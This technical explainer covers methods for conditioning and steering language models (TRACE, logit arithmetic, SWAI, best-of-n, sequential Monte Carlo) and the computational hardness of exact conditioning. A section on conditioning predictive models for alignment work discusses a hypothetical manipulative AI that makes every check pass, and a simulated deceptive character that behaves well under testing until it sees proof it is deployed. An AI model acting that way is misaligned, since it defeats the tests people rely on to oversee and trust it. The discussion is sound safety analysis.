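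### Computing the look-ahead with a simpler model

A classifier like FUDGE's has to predict from an unfinished text how the model is likely to continue. *TRACE Back from the Future* argues that this is hard to learn reliably. TRACE instead starts by training a hidden Markov model to approximate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a fixed set of states and produces one token from each. The tokens that follow depend only on the current state, so TRACE can average over all possible continuations without listing them.

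This works only with a simple attribute model. TRACE gives every token in the vocabulary a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together:

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)$$

The program works backward from the end of the text, computing the expected product of the remaining weights for each state of the hidden Markov model. It does this once and reuses the results for every text. At each token, it uses them to compute a completion probability that is exact for the hidden Markov model, and multiplies this by the language model's probability.

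TRACE added about 10% to the time per token on GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2B. A new attribute needs only a new set of weights, and fitting these for 76 fictional characters took about three seconds per character. In detoxification tests, TRACE outperformed FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts. But because its attribute model multiplies separate token weights, it gives "not good, bad" and "not bad, good" the same score.

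### Giving a large model a small model's training

Recent work uses the DExperts formula to transfer skills as well as style. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, wanted Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length and check its own work. Their expert was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to do this, and their anti-expert was the same model before that training. The difference between the two small models' logits represents what the training changed.

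A strength of 1 is a natural reference point because, if the large model were identical to the untrained small one, their logits would cancel and leave exactly those of the trained small model. The method assumes that the change training makes to the small model's logits also suits a larger model.

| Model | Average score on four math tests |
|---|---|
| Large model | 32.7 |
| Small reasoning model | 33.5 |
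| Large model steered by the small pair | 41.2 |
| Large model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 51.8 |
| Large model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 58.6 |

The steered model beat both models it was built from, so the large model contributed something the small one lacked. Fine-tuning the large model directly still worked much better, even with only 1,000 examples.

The model's score depended on the steering strength. On problems from AIME 2025, a contest for high-school students, the large model scored 8.3 without steering, 19.2 at a strength of 1 and 13.3 at 1.5. A strength of 0.5 lowered its score to 5.8. Zhang and colleagues also found that steering every token could make the text repetitive, so they left the first 100 tokens unsteered. On a second contest, the model scored 62.2 with this delay, 50.9 when steered from the first token and 57.2 without steering.

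Adding logits token by token requires all the models to share a vocabulary, so they usually have to come from the same family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. Every text is made of the same 256 possible bytes, so predictions from models with different vocabularies can be combined. The paper used a tuned and an untuned version of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to steer Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different developer. The combination consistently outperformed both Llama alone and the small tuned model.

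*CoGate* (2026), which proposes a method for generating secure code, raises a more basic objection. A ratio shows how much more probability the expert gives a token than another model does, but not whether the expert is confident. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.03 have a ratio of 20, and so do 0.0002 and 0.00001. The second ratio may be mostly noise because both probabilities are so small, but the DExperts formula multiplies by 20 in both cases. *CoGate* therefore makes the expert's influence depend on its confidence.

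### Word counts in place of helper models

Other recent work uses no helper models. SWAI, the method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, needs only texts sorted by attribute, such as news articles written for three reading levels. It compares each token's odds of appearing in the wanted texts with its odds in the others, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and divides by the standard error. The division keeps rare tokens from getting high scores by chance. Suppose the wanted texts contain 100,000 tokens and the others contain 200,000. A token that appears 200 times in the wanted texts and 100 times in the others scores about 11. A token that appears twice in the wanted texts and once in the others has the same ratio but scores only about 1.1.

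At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which makes each of these about 4.5 times as likely relative to the other 50. Like the keyword method, SWAI gives a token the same score in every context, but it can promote a token only if it is already among the 100 most probable.

The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each text had the intended property.

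| Method | Right reading level | Right politeness level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% |

There were three reading levels, so guessing would score about 33%. The other three methods scored close to that, which suggests that they had little effect on the reading level in this setup. Prompting was at a disadvantage because this version of Llama had no instruction tuning.

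SWAI's own result is better supported. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 percentage points. Asking for elementary text but using the scores for advanced text lowered it from 91.7% to 9.5%. So the effect depends on which words SWAI promotes, rather than on disturbing the logits. Three human annotators recognized the intended level 78% of the time for elementary text, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced, less often than GPT-4o did.

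*DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) applies the same scores to diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many rounds, in no fixed order. The method adds the scores at every blank in every round. The model fills the blanks it is most confident about first, so the scores also affect the order in which it fills them.

The two models in this study were instruction-tuned, so the comparison with prompting is more informative. On reading level, the method reached 56.5% with LLaDA-8B and 65.5% with Dream-7B, compared with 34.9% and 30.5% for prompting and 40.5% and 25.6% for activation steering. Its advantage over prompting was smaller on politeness, at 64.0% against 63.2% with LLaDA-8B and 60.5% against 52.6% with Dream-7B. An and Han suggest that a model can often write politely on request, but that reading level depends on word choice and grammar throughout the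 text.

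## Why conditioning exactly on a summary is hard

Suppose a user wants a story that matches a one-sentence summary $s$. Let $p(s \mid x)$ be the probability that a summarizer, given the finished text $x$, would write exactly $s$. By Bayes' rule, the exact conditional distribution is

$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x)\,p(s \mid x)}{p(s)}$$

To be likely under $p(x \mid s)$, a text needs both a high $p(x)$ and a high $p(s \mid x)$. Suppose one story has a log probability of −600 under the model, and the summary has a log probability of −14 given that story. For a second story, these values are −590 and −30. The totals are −614 and −620, so the first story is $e^6 \approx 400$ times as likely under $p(x \mid s)$, although the model on its own writes the second far more often.

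Putting "Summary:" and $s$ at the front and letting the model continue may produce a good story, but it doesn't sample from the distribution above. This is ordinary prefix conditioning, which samples exactly from the model's distribution over text that follows such a heading. Bayes' rule applies to that distribution too, but $p(x)$ is replaced by the distribution of texts that people publish under a summary, and $p(s \mid x)$ by the way those people summarize, which includes blurbs that hide the ending.

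### A rough summarizer inside GPT-2

People online often follow a long post with "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") and a short recap, so GPT-2 is likely to write a summary after a text that ends with "TL;DR:". To estimate $p(s \mid x)$ roughly, one can append "TL;DR:" and the summary $s$ to the text $x$, run GPT-2 once over the whole string, and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of $s$.

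Radford and colleagues used the prompt to write summaries, not to score them. They added it to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, generated 100 tokens with top-k sampling at k = 2, and kept the first three sentences. They then measured the overlap with reference summaries using ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases.

| Method | ROUGE average | Shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
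| Best trained summarizer at the time | 32.75 | 18.68 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 | 17.66 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 | 8.27 |
| Three random sentences of the article | 20.98 | 8.63 |
| GPT-2 without the prompt | 15.03 | 4.03 |

Removing the prompt lowered the score by 6.4 points, so it clearly had an effect. But the summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random, and slightly worse on word pairs. Radford and colleagues noticed that the summaries often focused on the end of the article and confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

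Scoring texts against a summary is easier than writing a summary, because $p(s \mid x)$ only has to be higher for texts that fit $s$ than for texts that don't. But the same faults would still affect the scores. If GPT-2 attends mostly to the end of a text, a story can score well because its last paragraph resembles $s$. A text that states the summary word for word near the end would probably score very well. Current models summarize much better than GPT-2 did, so this part of the problem has become easier.

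The score also requires a finished text. If a story is about a dog that runs away and comes home, adding "TL;DR:" halfway through prompts GPT-2 to summarize only the first half, in which the dog is still missing. Steering at that point would require the completion probability, which GPT-2 doesn't output.

### What it costs to draft and check

Without that number, we can still write complete drafts and check them. As an illustration, suppose the summary $s$ is 12 tokens long and its average probability over all the model's texts is $p(s) = e^{-36}$, or about 0.05 per token. Suppose also that its log probability given a text that fits it is about −16, which is a probability of 0.26 per token.

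Rejection sampling is exact and draws drafts until one is accepted. It would take $1/p(s) = e^{36} \approx 4 \times 10^{15}$ drafts on average. A million machines, each writing one draft per second, would need about 137 years.

Much of this sampling is wasted, because even a text that fits the summary well has only an $e^{-16}$ chance of acceptance, about one in nine million. The chance is so low because the summarizer could have worded the same summary in many other ways. Weighted sampling (or importance sampling) avoids discarding such texts. It draws $n$ texts, gives each the weight $p(s \mid x)$, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

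How large does $n$ have to be? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions about $e^D$ samples are both necessary and sufficient, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplies the samples. Here that is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid s)}\left[\ln \frac{p(x \mid s)}{p(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid s)}\bigl[\ln p(s \mid x)\bigr] - \ln p(s) = -16 + 36 = 20$$

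and $e^{20}$ is about $5 \times 10^8$. The million machines would finish in eight minutes, but a single one would need 15 years for one story.

The threshold of $e^D$ drafts isn't perfectly sharp. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorems also include a margin above or below $e^D$ and a term for how far the log weights stray from their average. If the summary's log probability ranged from −10 to −22 across fitting texts, for instance, the theorem would fix the number of drafts only to within a factor of about 160,000 either way.

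With far too few drafts, the method fails in a way that is hard to notice. With 1,000 drafts in the example above, a bound from Chatterjee and Diaconis implies at most a 0.14% chance that any of them gives the summary a log probability above −22.5. A typical text from the true distribution gives it −16, a probability more than 600 times as high. The program still selects a draft, which may look good compared with the other 999. The average weight, which is supposed to estimate $p(s)$, will almost certainly be too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the spread of the weights in the sample, since the sample doesn't contain the texts that would reveal the problem.

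Even an ordinary summary can require a KL divergence of 20 nats from the original model. Putting numbers into the paper's coin-flip example shows how. Changing 1,000 flips of a fair coin to 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives a divergence of only 0.02 nats per flip, but 20 nats over the sequence. Similarly, a small, steady change in every word of a long text can add up to as large a divergence as conditioning on one rare event.

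Better summarizers don't reduce $D$, either. The average of $D$ over the summaries that the model's own texts would receive equals the mutual information between text and summary, which is the amount that a summary reveals about its text. $D is near zero for "This is an article", which reveals almost nothing, and large for a summary that specifies the plot, because that summary is informative.

All of this applies to drafting blindly from $p(x)$ and checking afterwards. One draft would be enough if we had exact completion probabilities, as in the previous section. The remaining question is whether anyone can compute them.

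### Adding up every future

For a summary, the completion probability of a partial text $x_{\le i}$ is

$$p(s \mid x_{\le i}) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x_{\le i})\; p(s \mid x_{\le i}, y)$$

where $y$ runs over every possible ending. There are far too many endings to list, but a long sum isn't always a hard one, because there may be a formula for the total. Several results show that in general there isn't one, given standard assumptions about computation.

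*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2020) looks at distributions in which scoring a whole string is easy. Its main example uses logical formulas. A formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is *satisfiable* if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, where checking a proposed solution is quick but nobody knows a quick way to find one.

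Every string in the distribution is a formula followed by a solution, written as a row of 1s and 0s. Scoring a string is easy, since a program only has to check the solution. Generating one from left to right is hard, because after the formula the model must give the next token "1" a probability above zero exactly when some solution begins with 1. Adding a new first variable turns this into a test of whether any given formula is satisfiable. If the new variable is 1, the other variables must satisfy the original formula, and if it is 0, they must all be 0. The new formula always has a solution, but it has one beginning with 1 only if the original formula is satisfiable. A model with correct next-token probabilities would therefore solve satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, with a single prediction.

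More training doesn't remove this obstacle. Lin and colleagues' result holds even if the weights come from unlimited data and computation, or from an oracle. They assume only that no stored information of reasonable size makes these problems easy, which most researchers believe. Under that assumption, the model's size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the strings. They also proved that for some distributions, even approximating the nonzero probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

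They also asked what a model would have to give up to escape the limit.

| Type of model | Reasonable size | Quick to score a text | Quick to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary left-to-right model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based model (scores whole texts) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left-to-right model with hidden tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

The product $p(x)\,p(s \mid x)$ belongs in the second row. We can score a given text with it, up to the unknown constant $p(s)$, but sampling from it is slow. Lin and colleagues trained models of this form, multiplying a pretrained model's $p(x)$ by a learned score for the whole text, and got a small improvement in perplexity on all three datasets they tried.

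### A three-variable example

Lin and colleagues started from a distribution that no ordinary language model can represent. Pachet and Roy start from a model that is easy to run and show that a simple condition makes it hard. Their construction works for any formula, for example "(A or B) and (A or C)":

1. The model writes three tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. They stand for the values of A, B and C.
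2. It checks whether these values make the formula true, which is quick.
3. If they do, it writes the end marker.
4. If they don't, it writes one of two filler tokens at random and then the end marker.

Texts that satisfy the formula have four tokens, counting the end marker, and all other texts have five. Now condition on a length of exactly four. Five of the eight possible assignments make this formula true (all four with A = 1, and 011), so the probability of the condition is 5/8. The completion probabilities are just as easy to list:

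| Text so far | Endings that satisfy the formula | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 00 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The unconditioned model writes 1 and 0 equally often as its first token. A text that starts with 1 always meets the condition, while one that starts with 0 meets it a quarter of the time. Under the condition, 1 should therefore come first 80% of the time, since 0.5 × 1 is four times 0.5 × 0.25. A method that chose the first token without accounting for later ones would start with 0 half the time, and half of those texts would then reach "00", which has no valid ending.

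With $m$ variables, the probability of the condition is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^m$. Computing it exactly for any formula is therefore equivalent to counting the formula's solutions, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. With 100 variables, there are about $10^{30}$ assignments to check one by one. A rough estimate isn't easy in general either, because even telling zero from a positive number would settle whether the formula is satisfiable.

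Conditioning on this particular formula is easy, because rejection sampling would need only 1.6 drafts on average. The construction is hard only when the formula is long and its solutions are rare, which is also when rejection sampling needs too many drafts to be practical.

The same model shows that finding the single most probable text is hard. Each satisfying text has probability 1/8, while each other text has probability 1/16 because of the random filler token. The most probable text is therefore a solution whenever a solution exists.

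A summary can replace the length in this argument. Suppose the summarizer writes "the formula is true" or "the formula is false", whichever is correct. Both $p(x)$ and $p(s \mid x)$ are then trivial to compute, but sampling a text whose summary is "the formula is true" requires solving the formula. So no method can efficiently condition every language model on every summary, unless these famous problems turn out to be easy.

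### Conditions that stay easy

How hard a condition is depends on whether a small amount of stored information is enough to predict the future, not on how complicated the condition sounds. This applies even to a condition as simple as "exactly 100 tokens".

Suppose a model's next token depended only on the last token. The chance of ending after exactly 100 tokens would depend only on the last token and the number of tokens left. A program could compute every case once, working backward from the end. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the table would have about five million entries. But GPT-2's predictions depend on the entire prefix, so the table would need a row for every possible prefix. TRACE avoids this by using a hidden Markov model to compute the probabilities of future text, so the results are not exact for the language model itself.

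| Condition on the text | GPT-2 | Model with a small fixed set of states |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with given words | Easy | Easy |
| First two tokens are the same | Easy | Easy |
| Ends with given words | Hard in general | Easy |
| Has exactly 100 tokens or 12 syllables | Hard in general | Easy |
| Would receive summary $s$ | Hard in general | Depends on the summarizer |

Here "hard in general" means that no efficient method works for every model of this kind, though a given request may still succeed. Pachet and Roy note that language models often come close to meeting such conditions but miss by a syllable. These near misses are consistent with their results, but a worst-case theorem can't show that hardness causes them.

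*Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning*, a 2022 forum post by Adam Jermyn, makes this distinction slightly differently. Jermyn defines a prompt as any set of tokens fixed in advance, such as "happily ever after" as the last three words of a text. Fixing the end is one of the hard cases for a model that writes from left to right. Jermyn's own example of a hard condition is that a text begins with the factors of a large number. A valid opening exists, but the operator can't type it in without knowing the factors.

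### Writing the summary first

Training a model to write the summary $s$ before the text $x$ may not avoid the problem. Although $p(s)\,p(x \mid s)$ and $p(x)\,p(s \mid x)$ describe the same distribution over pairs, one order can be much harder than the other.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proved this using one-way functions. A function $f$ is one-way if $f(x)$ is easy to compute but, given $f(x)$ for a random $x$, it is infeasible to find any input that produces the same output. Much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. Let $X$ be a random string of $n$ bits, and consider the pair $(f(X), X)$, with the output written first.

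Suppose an efficient left-to-right program could generate these pairs with a KL error of at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Someone who knows only an output $y$ could put $y$ at the front and let the program continue. At least one time in $n$, the continuation would be an input that produces $y$. No efficient program can invert a one-way function that often for large $n$, so the KL error of any efficient program must then be greater than $\log_2 n$ bits.

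The task is trivial if $X$ is chosen first. A program can pick $X$ at random, write it down, and insert $f(X)$ in front. The same holds for a number followed by its prime factors, an earlier example that Arnon and colleagues credit to Wu. A program can easily choose two large primes and multiply them, but if it starts with the product, it must factor it to continue with the primes.

The theorem is more general than Lin and colleagues' result in one respect, because it covers programs that can only sample the next token and can't compute its probability. It also puts no limit on training, so the program may have been chosen with full knowledge of the target. Each step may reread everything written so far. A little private memory doesn't help much, since Arnon and colleagues showed how to do without $k$ bits of it at an overhead that grows roughly as $2^k$.

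If $f$ is a summarizer and $X$ is a text, a model that writes to a given summary starts with $f(X)$ and must then produce a text with that summary. If the summarizer were one-way, no such model could work, however much data it was trained on.

Two changes to the model avoid the theorem as stated. A model that can insert tokens anywhere can write the text first and then put the summary in front. A model with hidden tokens, as in Lin and colleagues' table, can draft the text privately, write the summary, and then copy out the text. But in both cases the model chooses the summary. If a user supplies $s$ in advance, a private draft is useful only if it happens to match $s$, so the model again has to spend compute on drafting and checking.

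### Training on pairs of summaries and texts

Ordinary summaries are not one-way functions, because a good summary gives many clues to the text, while a one-way function is designed so that its output gives no usable clue to its input. Given "A lost dog finds its way back to its family's old house", most people could write a fitting story. Near misses are also informative, unlike in factoring, where they are worthless. A story about a lost cat scores better than a tax guide, and a writer can improve it step by step.

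So it is reasonable to train a model on summaries followed by texts, and there is even a sense in which such training aims at exactly the right target. Suppose someone draws texts $x$ from GPT-2, draws a summary $s$ of each from GPT-2 with "TL;DR:", and trains a new model $q$ to write $x$ after seeing $s$. The average training loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\bigl[\ln q(x \mid s)\bigr] = C + \mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[D\bigl(p(x \mid s)\,\|\,q(x \mid s)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

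where $C$ doesn't depend on $q$. The loss is lowest when $q(x \mid s)$ equals $p(x \mid s)$ for every summary that can occur. Yang and Klein's classifier for FUDGE learned from GPT-2's own samples for a similar reason.

*2-TPG*, a model published on Hugging Face, applies the idea to a different condition, the last words of a text. It is the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, fine-tuned on its own output with the order of the tokens reversed. Given "The end of the story", it writes what might have come before. GPT-2 has difficulty writing a text that must end with particular words, but the reversed model can use those words as a prefix.

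Training, however, produces a new model rather than the old one conditioned on the summary. The formula guarantees only that the errors are small on average over the summaries that turn up in training. A summary with a probability of $e^{-36}$ almost certainly won't be among them, since even with ten million pairs the chance of seeing it once is about two in a billion. For that summary, $q$ has to generalize from others, and the loss doesn't measure how well it does so. If the pairs come from people instead of GPT-2, as they usually would in practice, even a perfect $q$ reproduces how people write to a summary, not GPT-2's $p(x \mid s)$.

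Pachet and Roy make this point about systems that fill gaps in text or music. Anticipation-RNN, for example, uses a separately trained model instead of conditioning a fixed music model exactly. Such systems can be fast and useful, but their samples are biased relative to the original model by an unknown amount. This bias doesn't matter to a user who only wants a good story, but it does to someone who wants to know what is likely under the original model, given the condition.

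Fine-tuning with a reward has a similar difficulty. *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* explains that if training maximizes a reward $r(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model, the ideal resulting distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. With $r(x) = \ln p(s \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$, this is exactly $p(x \mid s)$. Jermyn concludes that fine-tuning can in principle approximate any condition that the original model could satisfy. In practice, training has to sample texts that earn the reward, and finding something like the factors of a large number would take an unrealistic number of tries.

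### Proposals to get safe help by conditioning

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggested treating a powerful language model as a predictor of the world and asking it what people would write under favorable circumstances, such as what human researchers would write after spending years on making AI safe. They considered this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of language models, because prediction is a simple objective and they thought this made it easier to train a model that actually has that objective rather than another.

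The proposal depends on being able to impose the right condition. Hubinger and colleagues count prompting and fine-tuning as ways of conditioning, and they assume they can impose nearly any condition on what the model could observe. They acknowledge that many useful conditions are difficult to impose on current models. For instance, writing "New York Times" at the top of a prompt isn't the same as conditioning on the article really appearing on the newspaper's website. *Conditioning Generative Models*, an earlier post by Jermyn, goes further, supposing a model that stays a good model of the world whatever one conditions it on. Both works present these assumptions as thought experiments about future models. But the hardness results suggest that some conditions will stay hard to impose even on better models, because the obstacle is the computation rather than the model's knowledge.

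Conditions that fit into a prefix avoid the computational problem but still have the problem described at the start of this section. Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It generated text saying that there was unfortunately no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what an article with that title would contain. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the generated text claimed a full solution. They point out that the condition only selects articles that *claim* to solve the problem. Conditioning on a summary has the same weakness, since a summarizer given a bad proof will usually report that the author proved the theorem.

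One proposal is to add more observations to the condition, such as reviews by trusted experts, technical analyses and news coverage, and to train on text labeled with its true date and web address. Extra observations are easy to add to a prefix, but they make the condition less likely, which creates a danger that exact conditioning would not remove.

Applying Bayes' rule correctly can itself be dangerous. A brilliant solution that appeared today might come from a breakthrough by researchers, or from a deceptive AI trying to fool them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a breakthrough that passes every check is one in a billion, while the probability of a hidden manipulative AI is one in a million. Suppose also that such an AI would certainly make the checks come out right. Then a solution that passes every check is a thousand times more likely to come from the AI than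 from the researchers, and a perfect predictor would write what that AI would write.

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022) judged this risk to be very low for the models of the time, and argued for accepting some of it to reduce larger risks, such as running out of time. In a comment on their post, Jermyn noted that the risk depends heavily on the assumption that the manipulative AI can foresee which conditions people will impose and meet them almost with certainty. In the example, if it met them only once in ten thousand cases, the breakthrough would be ten times as likely as manipulation. Choosing conditions unpredictably might therefore offer some protection.

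Other posts propose conditions meant to rule out the bad explanation. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* describes a world that strictly bans machine learning, where researchers spend thousands of years on an alignment scheme that a machine can verify. Jermyn expects this to work very well if the model is perfect, then considers what changes when it isn't. Such a world is so improbable that drafting and checking would take far too many drafts, which leaves a prefix as the only practical method.

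*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives perhaps the clearest statement of why conditioning might be safe. Conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not how extreme. A predictor conditioned on someone having a lot of paperclips describes a person buying them, while an optimizer told to get a lot of paperclips might turn everything it can reach into paperclips. This argument holds for the exact conditional distribution, $p(x \mid a)$, but less well for the methods used to approximate it. Raising $p(a \mid x)$ to a high power, or keeping the best-scoring of very many drafts, favors high-scoring texts over likely ones, including texts that score well because of mistakes in the scorer. The safety argument therefore applies to a distribution that nobody knows how to sample from for many of the conditions these proposals need.

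According to the same post, tests may not expose a deceptive character simulated by the model, because it might behave well until it saw proof that it was dealing with the real world. The factors of RSA-2048 would be such proof, but nobody has publicly factored this 617-digit number, so testers can't show the character its factors. They could write that someone in the story knows the factors, but a character that can be fooled about this may be unreliable about other things, and it could also wait for many other signals.

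## Approximating the exact condition

A user who can't sample from $p(x \mid a)$ exactly can approximate it by generating more drafts per request, adding a function that predicts which drafts will succeed, using a second model, or doing another round of training. The methods below are roughly in order of setup effort, starting with the least. More computing brings the output of some methods closer to the exact conditional distribution, but it brings the output of others closer to a different distribution.

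### Keeping the best of several drafts

Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ drafts from the fixed model, in parallel if desired, and keeps the one with the highest score. If a fifth of the model's texts have the attribute, at least one of ten drafts will have it 89% of the time. That is often enough for a user who wants one good text and trusts the score. PPLM's ranking step alone controlled sentiment as well as its gradient updates did.

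But keeping the best draft isn't the same as sampling from $p(x \mid a)$. In the earlier example of three film reviews, the model writes the "fun" review 10% of the time, and exact conditioning raises this to 47.5%. The table compares keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts with the previous section's weighted sampling, which picks a draft with probability proportional to $p(a \mid x)$.

| Drafts | "Fun" when keeping the best | "Fun" when choosing by weight |
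|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 47% | 31% |
| 50 | 99% | 45% |
| No limit | 100% | 47.5% |

With six drafts, keeping the best one returns the "fun" review about as often as it should, but only by coincidence. It returns the "dull" review 0.07% of the time, when the exact share is 7.5%. With more drafts, it overshoots and increasingly returns whichever text scores highest. Choosing a draft with probability proportional to its weight approaches the exact shares more slowly, but it does converge to them.

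*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) combines the two rules by picking a draft with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ is a temperature. With $r = \ln p(a \mid x)$ and $\lambda = 1$ this is weighted sampling, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero it becomes best-of-n. The KL divergence from the corresponding target shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But at low temperatures most of the target's probability is on the single best text, so $n$ has to exceed one divided by that text's probability under the model that generates the drafts.

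Best-of-n also can't move very far from the original model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit of $\ln n - 1 + 1/n$ nats on the KL divergence, which is 1.4 for ten drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. Reaching the 20 nats of the earlier summary example would take about a billion drafts. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), this limit can be far too high when $n$ is large, because the true divergence levels off while the limit keeps rising.

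In general, no value of $n$ makes best-of-n reproduce the exact distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the factor by which best-of-n changes each text's probability. If $F$ is the share of the model's texts that score no higher than a given text, the factor for that text is $nF^{n-1}$, while the target requires a constant times $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is the strength. These agree for every text only if $\ln F$ rises linearly with the score $r$, and there is no reason to expect that of a real classifier.

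Best-of-Poisson, a variant in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), gets closer by making the number of drafts random. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its factor is the nearly exponential $(1 + \mu r)\,e^{\mu(r-1)}$, where $\mu$ sets the average number of drafts. Converting scores to ranks spreads them evenly, but the method then approximates a target defined by rank instead of the one given by Bayes' rule.

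### Sequential Monte Carlo

Best-of-n spends as much on a draft that went wrong in the first sentence as on a good one. *Sequential Monte Carlo* drops bad drafts early. It grows $N$ partial texts, called particles, in parallel and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** Add a token, a line or a sentence to each particle, drawn from a *proposal* $q$. The proposal can be the fixed model or a steered version of it.
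2. **Weight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the factor below.
3. **Resample.** Draw $N$ particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and then make all the weights equal.

For a one-token extension the factor is

$$\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \cdot \frac{\psi(x_{\le t})}{\psi(x_{<t})}$$

The first ratio corrects for drawing from $q$ instead of the model. The function $\psi$, called a *twist*, estimates how promising an unfinished text is. At the last step, the true score $p(a \mid x)$ replaces $\psi$.

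Suppose the summary is "A lost dog finds its way home", and four particles share an opening with $\psi = 0.02$. The model itself is the proposal, so the first ratio is 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Sentence added | New $\psi$ | Weight | Share | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog slipped out through the gate. | 0.060 | 3.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| The dog chased a truck out of town. | 0.048 | 2.4 | 40% | 1.6 |
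| The dog fell asleep on the porch. | 0.010 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.3 |
| The neighbor bought a boat. | 0.002 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.1 |

The most likely draw leaves two copies each of the gate story and the truck story, and the copies then continue independently. The boat story has probably been dropped after two sentences, whereas best-of-n would have completed it.

Resampling reduces variety, because the copies share everything written so far. After enough rounds, all the particles may be continuations of one early sentence. Many programs therefore resample only when the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, falls below a threshold. Here it is $36/15.02 \approx 2.4$ out of 4. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives a third of the particles as an example threshold. With that threshold, the program would keep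 all four particles and carry their weights into the next round.

The output approaches $p(x \mid a)$ as the number of particles grows, whatever twist we use. This is because when we multiply the factors over a whole text, each $\psi$ in a numerator cancels the same $\psi$ in the next denominator, leaving only $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)/q(x)$. But with a bad twist, the sampler discards the wrong particles and may need an impractical number of them.

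Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) show in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that the best twist is the completion probability. If the twist $\psi$ were exact and the proposal were proportional to $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\psi(x_{\le t})$, every weight would equal 1 and a single particle would be an exact sample. FUDGE uses this proposal with an estimated $\psi$ and leaves out the weights. Restoring them would give a method that, unlike FUDGE alone, improves with more computation.

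### Conditions that an unfinished text can fail

Loula and colleagues applied the algorithm to code and other formal languages, where a program can often detect an error early in the text. They separated the conditions that are quick to check from those that are slow. The quick ones, such as obeying a grammar, go into the proposal, which blocks every token the grammar forbids. Blocking alone distorts the distribution, as in the earlier example of openings A and B. To correct this, the algorithm multiplies each particle's weight by the share of probability the model put on permitted tokens. If that share is 2%, the weight falls to 2% of its former value.

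The program runs computationally heavy checks only on the particles. For Python, it executes the finished part of each script on a test case and looks for errors. Since half a line of code can't run, the particles advance one line at a time.

| Task | Model alone | Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a goal in a planning language | 0.063 | 0.419 |
| Designing drug-like molecules | 0.132 | 0.577 |
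| Python for data science | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 0.531 | 0.620 |

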